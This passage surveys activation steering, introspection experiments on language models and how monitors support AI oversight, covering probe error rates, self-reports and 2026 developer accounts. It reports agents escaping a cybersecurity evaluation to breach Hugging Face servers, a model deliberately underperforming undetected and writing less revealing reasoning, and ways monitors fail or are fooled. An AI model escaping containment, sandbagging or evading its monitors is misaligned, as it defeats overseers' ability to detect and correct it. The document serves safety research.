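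If c is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the cosine is 0.6. If h is (1, 4), the cosine is 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first case turns on the steering, and the software then adds v at every later step. (In practice the method also applies a nonlinear function to the projection.)

To find c for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a harmless one, and took the main direction of variation in the activations. They found the refusal vector, v, from 10,000 pairs of refusing and complying replies. Neither step changed the model's weights. In one example, a small Qwen model with v always on refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the switch, it answered, but it incorrectly listed the European Union as the first country.

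A switch like this makes the same change whether the match is weak or strong. *GAPS* (2026) replaces it with a separate gate for each number in h. One part of each gate allows a change only if the number's current value is more typical of the unwanted concept than of the desired one.

Nguyen and Vu (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, compare steering to controllers, the devices that hold a machine at a set value. They show that common steering methods act as proportional controllers, which push in proportion to the current error. A heater that works this way can settle slightly below the target temperature, because its output shrinks as the room gets warmer. Nguyen and Vu add a term that accumulates errors from layer to layer, which corrects a persistent shortfall, and a term that opposes rapid change, which reduces overshoot.

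The controller in *Right Token, Right Time* accumulates errors from token to token instead. Steering every token makes a model's writing less fluent, so Eshraghi and colleagues fix the share of tokens that the software may steer. The probability of steering a token rises with the distance between the activations and the desired behaviour, both at that token and over recent ones. At the same share, this controller and a simpler gate that uses only the current token changed behaviour more and preserved fluency better than the other methods tested. When the aim was to reduce toxic language, they were also the only methods that followed instructions better than the unsteered model, according to both judges, at every share tested.

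### When the monitor changes what it reads

A controller that responds to a model's activations and also changes them can "oscillate or drift", as Eshraghi and colleagues put it. Minsky had the same worry about parts of a mind that watch each other too closely. A simplified version of the paper's analysis, without the memory of past errors, shows how it happens. Let s be how well the activations match the desired behaviour:

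next s = φ × s + g × (1 if steered, 0 if not) + constant

φ is the share of s that carries over to the next token, and g is the effect of one push. If each unit of shortfall raises the probability of steering by κ, the average distance from the level where s would settle is multiplied by φ − gκ at every token. With φ = 0.8 and gκ = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.5, so a distance of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25. With gκ = 2, it is −1.2, and the distance goes from 1 to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73. The controller overcorrects each time by more than the last. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, which would limit the swings without ending them.

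Eshraghi and colleagues prove that their full controller is stable for a range of settings, but only if the model responds to steering in this linear way. They do not claim a guarantee for real text generation.

A probe's readings can become inaccurate even when the controller is stable. Researchers usually train a probe on activations from ordinary runs, and steering can produce activations that never occur in those runs. In the earlier example of a probe for harmful requests, the weights were (2, −1), the bias was −1, and a token with activations (1.5, 0.5) had a harm probability of 82%. Suppose a controller reacts by subtracting 0.6 times the weights from the activations. They become (0.3, 1.1), the score falls from 1.5 to −1.5, and the probability drops to 18%. The request hasn't changed, and the subtraction would lower the score even if the model still represented the harmful request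 in other activations and went on to answer it.

The controller in *Right Token, Right Time* avoids the most direct form of this problem by reading the activations at each token before it steers them. But its later readings still depend on text that the model wrote under steering, which may differ from anything in the probe's training data. Developers could retrain the monitor on steered runs, but the new monitor would change the steering, which would change the activations again.

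Withholding an answer or sending it to a reviewer does not change the activations, so the monitor continues to read the kind of input it was trained on. Retrying until the monitor accepts an answer is less safe, even without steering, because it favours answers that the monitor wrongly accepts. The monitor in the ten-case example accepts a quarter of wrong answers and five sixths of right ones. If 95% of the model's attempts at a hard question are wrong, about 85% of the answers that monitor accepts will be wrong. That is better than 95%, but each of those wrong answers now comes with the monitor's approval. Training a model on a monitor's score can also favour answers that the monitor wrongly accepts.

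A separate measure of the result can show whether an intervention worked. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses one for models that control robots. Earlier methods held selected activations at a constant value, which often made the robot worse at its task because the value didn't adapt to changing situations. The new controller compares the current height with a target, such as twice the starting height, and adjusts the steering to reduce the difference. Height is a physical quantity, so the controller can't reduce the difference just by changing the activations that a probe reads. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to check the finished answer with a test or a second monitor that isn't used for steering.

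## Whether a language model can monitor itself

People add monitors to a language model to withhold, redirect or steer its answers. The model might be able to do some of this work without them, and since it can describe itself in words, the obvious test is to ask it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do.

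Language models learn from human writing, including many descriptions of how people think, feel and write. A model can produce a plausible account of its own thinking by imitating such descriptions, whatever is happening in its layers. Its statements about itself are therefore weak evidence unless an experiment connects them to its activations, and researchers disagree about what kind of connection would be enough.

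### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. The elephant report doesn't meet this definition, because imitation of human writers is a much more likely cause. A report from another conversation does. Gemini Pro 1.0, running at a low temperature (the setting that controls randomness), estimated that its temperature was low, based on how consistent and accurate its recent answers had been. The temperature helped cause this report by affecting the answers on which the model based its estimate.

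Anyone else could have read the same answers and made the same estimate. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore set a stricter condition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. The process must give more reliable information about the internal state than any process an outsider could run with as little computation. The temperature reports fail this test. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) explain that the reports in Song and colleagues' experiments followed the style of the text rather than the actual temperature setting. A model usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after writing a "factual" one.

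Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's report on its own internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, may only be repeating a sentence from its training. The state must influence the report internally, not through text that the model has already written, which excludes the temperature estimate. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and not just turn the state into words. If researchers stimulate whatever makes a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that word has become the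 most likely one.

The last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* sets a similar condition and shows why accurate reports don't prove that a model meets it. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. The report would often be correct, and the alteration would have caused it, but the rule would not represent the model's states any more than a smoke alarm represents a fire. Such a rule might be enough for a developer who only wanted a warning, but it would be a poor basis for believing anything else the model reported about itself.

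### Planting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested Claude models with concept injection, which adds a known concept to a model's activations and so provides a right answer to compare with the model's report. To make a vector for the concept "bread", he recorded the activations at one layer just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for the same request with other words:

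v = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

If a layer had only two activations, and these were (5, 2) for "bread" and (1, 3) on average, v would be (4, −1). The software then steers the model by adding a multiple of this vector at the same layer, so an injection strength of 2 would add (8, −2). The new element is that the model must also answer a question about the steering. The prompt states that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so in half of the trials. The question is whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the words "Trial 1" and continues while the model writes its answer.

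An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims a detection, and only then names the right concept. The order matters because steering a model toward bread makes it write about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% was the highest success rate, reached with the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Weaker injections usually went undetected, and stronger ones dominated the answer. With a strong "dust" injection, the model reported a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. In another failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

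The same vectors did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer is no, which suggests that injection does not simply make a model say yes. Opus 4.1 also still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it did not seem to claim a detection only to be able to mention the concept. Detections were much rarer without the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

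### Making a forced word seem intended

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model sees a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind. The researcher fills in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally answers that the word was an accident.

Lindsey then added the bread vector to the activations for the sentence, before the forced reply. The model became more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason. Adding the vector for a different word, or adding the bread vector after the reply, did not have the same effect.

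The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's answer must have depended on activations stored before the forced word. Those activations need not include a record of intentions. The model may check whether a word fits what it had already computed about the context, and the injection made "bread" fit. Such a check would still use the model's own earlier processing, and the model disowns forced words even when nothing is injected. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1, whereas injections in the detection experiment worked best at a different layer. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

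### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only when the model both detected the injection and named the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured detection and naming separately in two large open models, using 821 concepts. The percentages below leave out garbled and off-topic answers.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
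|---|---|---|
| Claimed an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False claims without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

There were so few trials without an injection that the true rate of false claims could still be several per cent. The wrong guesses are more informative, because a model that could partly read the injected concept should make near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Qwen instead guessed "apple" about three quarters of the time, and the other wrong guesses in both models also tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things. Qwen tends to say "apple" anyway, giving it a probability of 97% when someone asks it to name a word. Llama has no such tendency, yet "apple" was its most frequent wrong guess too, and Lederman and Mahowald can't explain why.

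They propose that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The right names would then come from the steering itself, which keeps making the injected word more likely as the model writes. Three further experiments with Qwen support this:

- When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, the model claimed detections about as often. With injections at later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often.
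- In trials at some of the earlier layers, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words of the answer. Right ones took longer, up to about 43 words on average.
- In the original prompt, the model replies "Ok" to the explanation of the experiment. Replacing "Ok" with the concept's name raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

A model may still have some information about an injected concept after the injection ends. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which the injection stopped before the model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, answered. The model identified "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but it also chose "programming" in 43.0% of cases when the concept was something else. The results for "love" are better evidence because the model chose it 8.1 times as often when it was the injected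 concept as when it wasn't, although it identified it in only 38.9% of cases. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the stored effects of an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising that anything was injected.

Part of the 53.9% is probably due to the model's tendency to agree with strange suggestions. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen similarly framed questions whose answers were plainly no. At one setting with a high detection rate, the injected model claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials, and claimed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed to have received one itself. At the layers that Lederman and Mahowald rely on, it claimed to have received an injection more often than it made any of these other claims, so it did detect some injections.

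The comparison with another model also shows that such results are fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between the two kinds of claim as evidence of direct access to internal states. They later found that the prompt about another model was longer, and that an equally long prompt about Qwen itself also reduced detection at early layers. They have since lost confidence in that interpretation.

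*Can LLMs Introspect?* tests whether the models detect that their activations were altered or only that something is unusual. If every trial is either normal or injected, the results can't distinguish these possibilities, because both are true in exactly the same trials. The paper adds a third kind of trial, in which the prompt alone pushes the model toward a concept, without altering the activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart, so they seem to detect an unusual state regardless of its cause.

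### The components that detect the disturbance

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this detection inside Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model. The researchers injected 500 concepts, usually at layer 37, and changed later components one at a time. The most important component was the feed-forward block at layer 45, which processes each token separately. Replacing its output with the average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

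The researchers then broke the activity of such blocks into simpler features and found two groups that work together. One group, which they call evidence carriers, is most common in the layers just after the injection. Each evidence carrier becomes more active as the activations move in a particular direction. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to surprise and interjections in informal writing. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and no small set is essential.

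The other group, the gates, is concentrated from layer 45 onward. Gates push the answer toward "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers suppress them, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how features that each respond to one direction can together detect a disturbance in either direction. Let x be how far an injection moves the activations along some line:

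carrier A = max(0, x)

carrier B = max(0, −x)

gate = max(0, 3 − A − B)

Without an injection, x is 0 and the gate's value is 3. Carrier A reduces the gate to 1 when x is 2, and carrier B does the same when x is −2. Real gates also fall as the injection grows in either direction. This pattern is evidence against the idea that some vectors trigger detection merely because they happen to point toward "yes", since the opposite vectors would then point toward "no". Injecting the difference between two easily detected concepts triggered detection in both directions for 23.3% of pairs.

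When the researchers kept the injection but reset up to 200 gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To test naming separately, they started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought and let the model finish the sentence. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, and naming worked best with injections in late layers. The separation between detection and naming that Lederman and Mahowald inferred from answers therefore also appears in the model's components.

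These gates and carriers amount to a small monitor built into the model. It is more elaborate than a detector of unusually large activations, but the experimental results can be explained without assuming that it represents the model's states as states.

### What later training contributes

Gemma learned to tell injected trials from normal ones during later training, after it had learned to predict text. The version trained only to predict text claimed an injection in 42.3% of normal trials, at least as often as in injected ones, and its gate pattern was much weaker.

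To find which training stage matters, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage. The score here is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false claims, so 0 means no discrimination. The score was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and +9.8 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

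The researchers then ran their own variations of this stage. Standard DPO gave a score of +14.4. Training the model only to imitate the better answers from similar pairs gave −13.5, so the contrast between answers seems to matter more than the answers themselves. The training data didn't need to cover any particular subject. The paper doesn't establish why learning to prefer one answer over another should produce a detector of altered activations. Even the published DPO version detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of trials.

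Later training also hides some of the ability. Models learn to refuse certain requests, and many learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. As with the cautious bets of the wagering networks, some of this change may come from a lower threshold for saying yes.

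The researchers also trained a single vector to encourage correct reports and added it to the model's activations in every trial. On 100 concepts outside its training, the vector raised detection by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, without any false claims. A lower threshold can't explain this result so easily. The vector seems mainly to make the model more likely to report what its components already detect.

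### Reporting and steering its own activations

In neurofeedback, people see a score calculated from their brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this technique for language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They ran sentences about good and bad behaviour through a model, measured how far its activations lay along a chosen direction, and converted the result into a label of 0 or 1. They then showed the model a series of sentences with their labels and asked it to predict the label of a new sentence.

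Predictions improved with more examples. They were best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse for directions without an obvious meaning, especially those along which the activations varied little. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small "metacognitive space" within their activations. Even within that space, the models did much worse than an ideal observer of the activations would have.

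The labels come from the activations, but a reader may guess them from the examples alone. If "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" has one label and a cruel version has the other, the pattern is easy to see. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this by shuffling the moral labels before using them to find the direction. The new direction was still a real property of the activations, but it no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label. For directions that Ji-An and colleagues had found without moral labels, a simple classifier given only the input words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models.

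The same objection applies to a test of beliefs. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models false information that conflicted with what they had learned, such as a wrong capital for France, and asked them to report which belief was stronger internally. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did this task as well as the models or better. The first paper also reports that changing a model's internal state changed its report, which the names can't explain. This supports a causal link between the state and the report, but a report can depend on a state without the model representing that it is in that state.

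Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations by writing a sentence that would get a particular label. The models succeeded, but a model can do this by choosing a suitable topic, such as a kind act. Aoki and colleagues prevented this by making the model write the same sentence 50 times. After each attempt, the model received a score from 0 to 100, which a probe calculated from its activations. They told the model to raise the score but didn't explain what the score meant. In some sessions one label earned a higher score, in others the opposite label did, and in others the score was random.

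For neutral sentences taken from a collection of positive and negative ones, the probe's reading became more positive in all three kinds of session, including those with random scores. Some comparisons across the four models and three datasets showed significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) also held the sentence fixed and found small but significant effects in three of ten models.

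This test is hard because the model has to use only 50 scores to find one unnamed direction among thousands. Models do better when the instruction names the target. For instance, Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence. Their activations represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it, and offering a reward worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it did not affect the text the model wrote.

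Control of this kind doesn't require monitoring. The word "aquariums" is in the prompt, and a model may represent it more strongly because the instruction marks it as important, without checking whether it is succeeding. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* describes other research from 2026 that identified a small set of representations that models use in reasoning, can put into words and can change on instruction. That result fits Ji-An and colleagues' finding that models can report only part of their activity, but it doesn't show how much of the rest affects their behaviour.

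### Compared with a purpose-built monitor

A probe reads a layer's activations directly, but a model's report about itself has to pass through later layers that are also producing fluent text, and through gates that favour "No". Some of the evidence is lost as a result. Lederman and Mahowald converted each layer's activations into word probabilities in trials where the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in runs without an injection. A monitor that read those layers could have caught injections that the model denied.

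Training makes the reports far more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who used a LoRA adapter to train models to report injections. The best detection accuracy was 95.5%, with new concepts named correctly 71.2% of the time and no false claims. A model trained this way resembles the oracles trained to describe another model's activations, except that its answer becomes part of the text it then uses.

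An outside program could do still better on this task without any training. It could run the same text again without the injection and check whether the activations differ by more than rounding error. Injections are therefore a convenient way to test self-monitoring, but a poor example of what developers need it for.

In ordinary use, nobody adds anything to the activations. If a model recognises a test or follows a hidden goal, its weights and text produce the activations behind that behaviour in the normal way, so a detector that reacts to unusual states might not react to them. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injections in training, so the detector must have developed for some other purpose, but no one has shown what it was.

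*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found a moderate overlap between the components involved in reporting artificially changed signals and those involved in reporting signals that arise in the model's own processing. The paper suggests that the mechanism for reporting ordinary signals may include the anomaly detector along with other parts. It doesn't establish that models without special training have privileged access to these signals.

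Earlier work on arithmetic, described by Ji-An and colleagues, is less encouraging. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly reported the steps it used to multiply 5 by the square root of 0.64 and round the result down. But when it added 36 and 59, it used several mechanisms at once, including one for sums near 92, and reported steps it had not used. A model could produce both reports by giving the textbook method for each problem, and the first would be correct only because the model happened to calculate that way.

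## What monitors give to people who oversee AI systems

People who oversee an AI system want transparency, which means knowing why it acted as it did, and oversight, which means catching and stopping harmful acts. A monitor can provide one without the other. A probe can stop an answer about weapons without showing the reason for its score. The descriptions in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 helped explain why the model answered in Russian, but only after it had replied.

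### Explaining an act and stopping one

Overseers need warnings early, because a warning about data theft is much less useful once the data is gone. This favours probes, which score each token as the model writes it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take far too much compute to run on all of a company's traffic.

An investigator looking for an explanation usually has time to check several wrong suggestions to find a right one, but a program that blocks answers acts on every flag immediately, so each mistake affects a user.

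A probe provides a little transparency, since people can see which token scored highest and read the passage around it. But the score doesn't show whether the model was obeying its user, following a planted instruction or pursuing a hidden goal. Gnosis shows less, because it outputs one probability for a whole answer without marking the step that failed. Oracles and NLAs can name a topic or a possible motive, but even a true description of the activations may not explain the behaviour, because a model doesn't use everything it represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to an explanation by editing a description and seeing the model's answers change.

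Oversight also depends on where the monitors run. In July 2026, agents using an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour (conduct the developers did not intend) were not active in those evaluations, so better classifiers would have made no difference.

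### When harm is rare

Suppose a developer monitors a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its flags are right. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the review takes about 840 hours and finds one harmful exchange about every nine hours.

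The same calculation in odds shows what a second check would add:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds that an exchange is harmful start at 1 to 9,999. A flag from the first monitor multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, raising them to about 0.009 to 1. If a second check with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate then examines the flagged exchanges, a second flag multiplies the odds by another 95, to about 0.86 to 1, so 46% of the remaining flags are correct. On average, 85.5 harmful exchanges and 100 harmless ones remain, and reviewing them takes about 15 hours. However, the developer misses an average of 4.5 more harmful exchanges than with the first monitor alone.

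This result holds only if the two checks make errors independently, so that the second wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless exchanges that the first wrongly flagged. This may be unrealistic, because a security engineer's question about malware can look like an attack to both a probe and a language model. The table shows the results if the second check repeats more of the first one's false alarms but still catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives.

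| False alarms repeated by the second check | Harmless exchanges still flagged | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 46% |
| 5% | 500 | 15% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% |

In every row, the second check could have a false-alarm rate of 1% over the whole million exchanges, so testing each check separately would not reveal the difference between the rows. The developer has to run both checks on the same cases and count the mistakes they share.

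Shared misses matter more when a flag from either check is enough. If the misses are independent, both checks miss a harmful exchange 0.5% of the time (10% × 5%). If the second check misses only exchanges that the first also misses, the figure is 5%, ten times as high. In the two-step arrangement, shared misses don't raise the miss rate, because the second check never receives what the first one missed. Accepting a flag from either check also produces about 20,000 false alarms.

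Cunningham and colleagues present evidence that a probe complements a language model better than a second language model does. That evidence comes only from attacks, so it concerns the attacks that both monitors miss and doesn't show how often a probe and a language model would raise the same false alarms.

### Checking the monitor

A monitor is a trained network, so it may be as hard to understand as the model it reads. If people can't trust the model because it is opaque, it seems they can't trust an opaque monitor either. Adding a third network to check the monitor would raise the same problem.

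People can inspect a simple probe by calculating how much each activation contributed to a score and which change would have reversed the classification. A linear probe is too simple to have plans or goals of its own, although its scores may shift if the model's activations differ between tests and real use.

Inspecting a probe's weights may not reveal what the probe detects. The weights are thousands of numbers, and most of the activations they multiply have no plain meaning on their own. In *Rift*, reading the weights wouldn't have shown whether the probe had learned to detect lies or the template that all the lies came from.

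People can test any monitor on cases with known answers, so they don't have to build another network to check it. Similarly, a doctor can rely on a blood test without understanding its chemistry if others have tried it on people with and without the disease.

A test of a monitor has to be large if harm is rare. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags none of n harmless test cases. If its true false-alarm rate were f, the chance of that result would be (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. With 300 cases, the developer can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases, and even a rate of 0.01% could mean 100 false alarms in a million exchanges. Harmful cases are harder to collect. A monitor that catches 90 out of 100 harmful cases could have a true detection rate from about 82% to 95%.

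These limits also depend on the test cases resembling those in real use. The uneven results of deception probes show how badly this condition can fail. Training a network against its monitor can make the monitor less reliable, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

The objection is therefore weak for a probe that detects requests for cyberattacks, because developers can collect many known examples. It is much stronger for a verbaliser that describes a hidden motive, because the verbaliser is a large network and nobody has confirmed descriptions of naturally occurring motives to check its output against. People can still use that output as a source of hypotheses. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, recommends using NLAs this way, paired with independent validation.

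A test is more convincing if the people who run it didn't build the monitor. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several flaws, one of which could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. Measuring a classifier's accuracy on test cases would not have exposed this flaw, because the unmonitored actions would never have reached the classifier.

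OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Outsiders therefore learned that the safeguards had flaws, but not enough to judge how well they work now.

### Monitors built from the model they read

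Activation oracles and NLAs start as copies of the monitored model, which helps them interpret its activations. But a copy may also repeat the model's errors. If the model has learned something false, a copy will probably accept answers based on it. Bersia and Gaintseva's results suggest a related danger, because their oracles did worst when they were made from a copy with the same secret as the monitored model.

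A copy might also carry over a hidden goal and a tendency to conceal it, and training the copy to describe activations might not remove either. So far, this is only a possibility. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles had a blind spot for a word, but that can happen without any motive to conceal the word.

A linear probe can use only what the monitored model represents, so it can't fill gaps in the model's knowledge, but it doesn't inherit the model's goals. Its other weaknesses come from the examples and labels that people chose for training it.

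Shared origin also affects how much weight to give to repeated observations. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks), describes a verbaliser made from an earlier version of the same model. The summary counts consistent mentions of a concept across tokens as solid evidence, which would be right if the verbaliser's mistakes were independent. If it wrongly mentions a test at 10% of tokens, the chance of five independent mistakes in a row is 1 in 100,000, but the chance could be close to 10% if one bias causes all five.

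*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same concern about Anthropic's evaluations more generally. The models that judged Opus 4.8 were mostly from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The article argues that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

An overseer can use a related model to read the activations, then check the result against evidence that doesn't depend on that model. In the Opus 4.6 audit, for example, an investigator could examine the faulty training data directly, whether or not the verbaliser's descriptions were true.

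### A model's own report as evidence

A model's report about itself is even less independent, because the model under investigation writes it. The report is evidence for an outsider only if the model would be more likely to write it when it is true than when it is false.

As an invented example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and asks the model whether it has one. Models without a hidden goal deny having one 99% of the time, and models with one deny it 95% of the time. After a denial, the chance of a hidden goal falls only from 1% to 0.96%. After an admission, it rises to 4.8%, because models with a hidden goal are five times as likely to admit to one as models without. The auditor should therefore investigate an admission, but a denial is very weak evidence that the model has no hidden goal.

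Nobody knows how often models' reports about their naturally occurring goals are wrong. Models' reports were unreliable even about concepts that researchers had planted, though special training made those reports much better. An auditor could treat a trained model's reports like the output of any other monitor with known error rates, but only for the kinds of states on which researchers had tested it. The model itself might be able to use the reports before they are reliable enough for an auditor. A model that rechecks a sum whenever it detects doubt loses little if the signal is often wrong, while an auditor who relies on a false denial may approve a dangerous model.

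Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is better evidence than an answer to a direct question, because a model often needs the text to work out a hard problem, but the model can still shape that text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the company's most capable released model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to stress that the measurement covers only reasoning the model writes down. A low figure could therefore mean either that the model rarely reasons this way or that it rarely does so in writing.

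### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI published evidence in September that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and has more control over what it writes there. In some tests, OpenAI's monitors failed to detect that Astra was deliberately doing badly. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Other tests found that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

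According to passages of the system card in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one of the alternatives. The passages describe the main value of monitoring for misalignment as greater visibility into misbehaviour and an additional layer of protection. To prevent harm, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own alignment, its tendency to behave as its developers intend.

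OpenAI already uses its models' internal activations to decide what to examine more closely. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described classifiers that read these activations at every token a model generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a probable violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule favours safety when the evidence is unclear, but it is practical only if the earlier stages remove most false alarms. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

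On 29 October, OpenAI said that its probes are set to catch as many cases as possible, even if that causes false alarms, and that a language model reviews what they flag. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so the company also sends the language model a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag.

Such a sample has limited value when harm is very rare. In the earlier example, the first monitor left 989,911 exchanges unflagged, including the 10 harmful ones it missed. A 5% sample would contain about 49,500 exchanges, five times as many as the monitor flagged, and would have only a 40% chance of including any of the 10. Random checks are better at revealing common types of misbehaviour that the probes consistently miss.

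NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* says that OpenAI sends training runs for its most advanced models, and its own staff's use of the coding agent Codex, to the language-model reviewer without filtering them through the probes first. A probe's miss therefore can't keep a case in that traffic from reaching the reviewer.

To test the system, OpenAI replayed the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident. The new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. In a real case in September, the monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and a person began to review it three minutes later. These are OpenAI's own accounts,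 and the replay used an incident it had already studied. Neither case shows what the probes contributed, because the later stages read the agents' text and actions.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that the probes Google and Anthropic described in January look for misuse by people and don't address misalignment in the model. To check for misalignment, Anthropic ran an automated behavioural audit of Claude Opus 5 and monitored the model's use inside the company, according to its July system card. The audit gave Opus 5 the company's best alignment results so far, but a behavioural audit scores what a model does and can't by itself show why.

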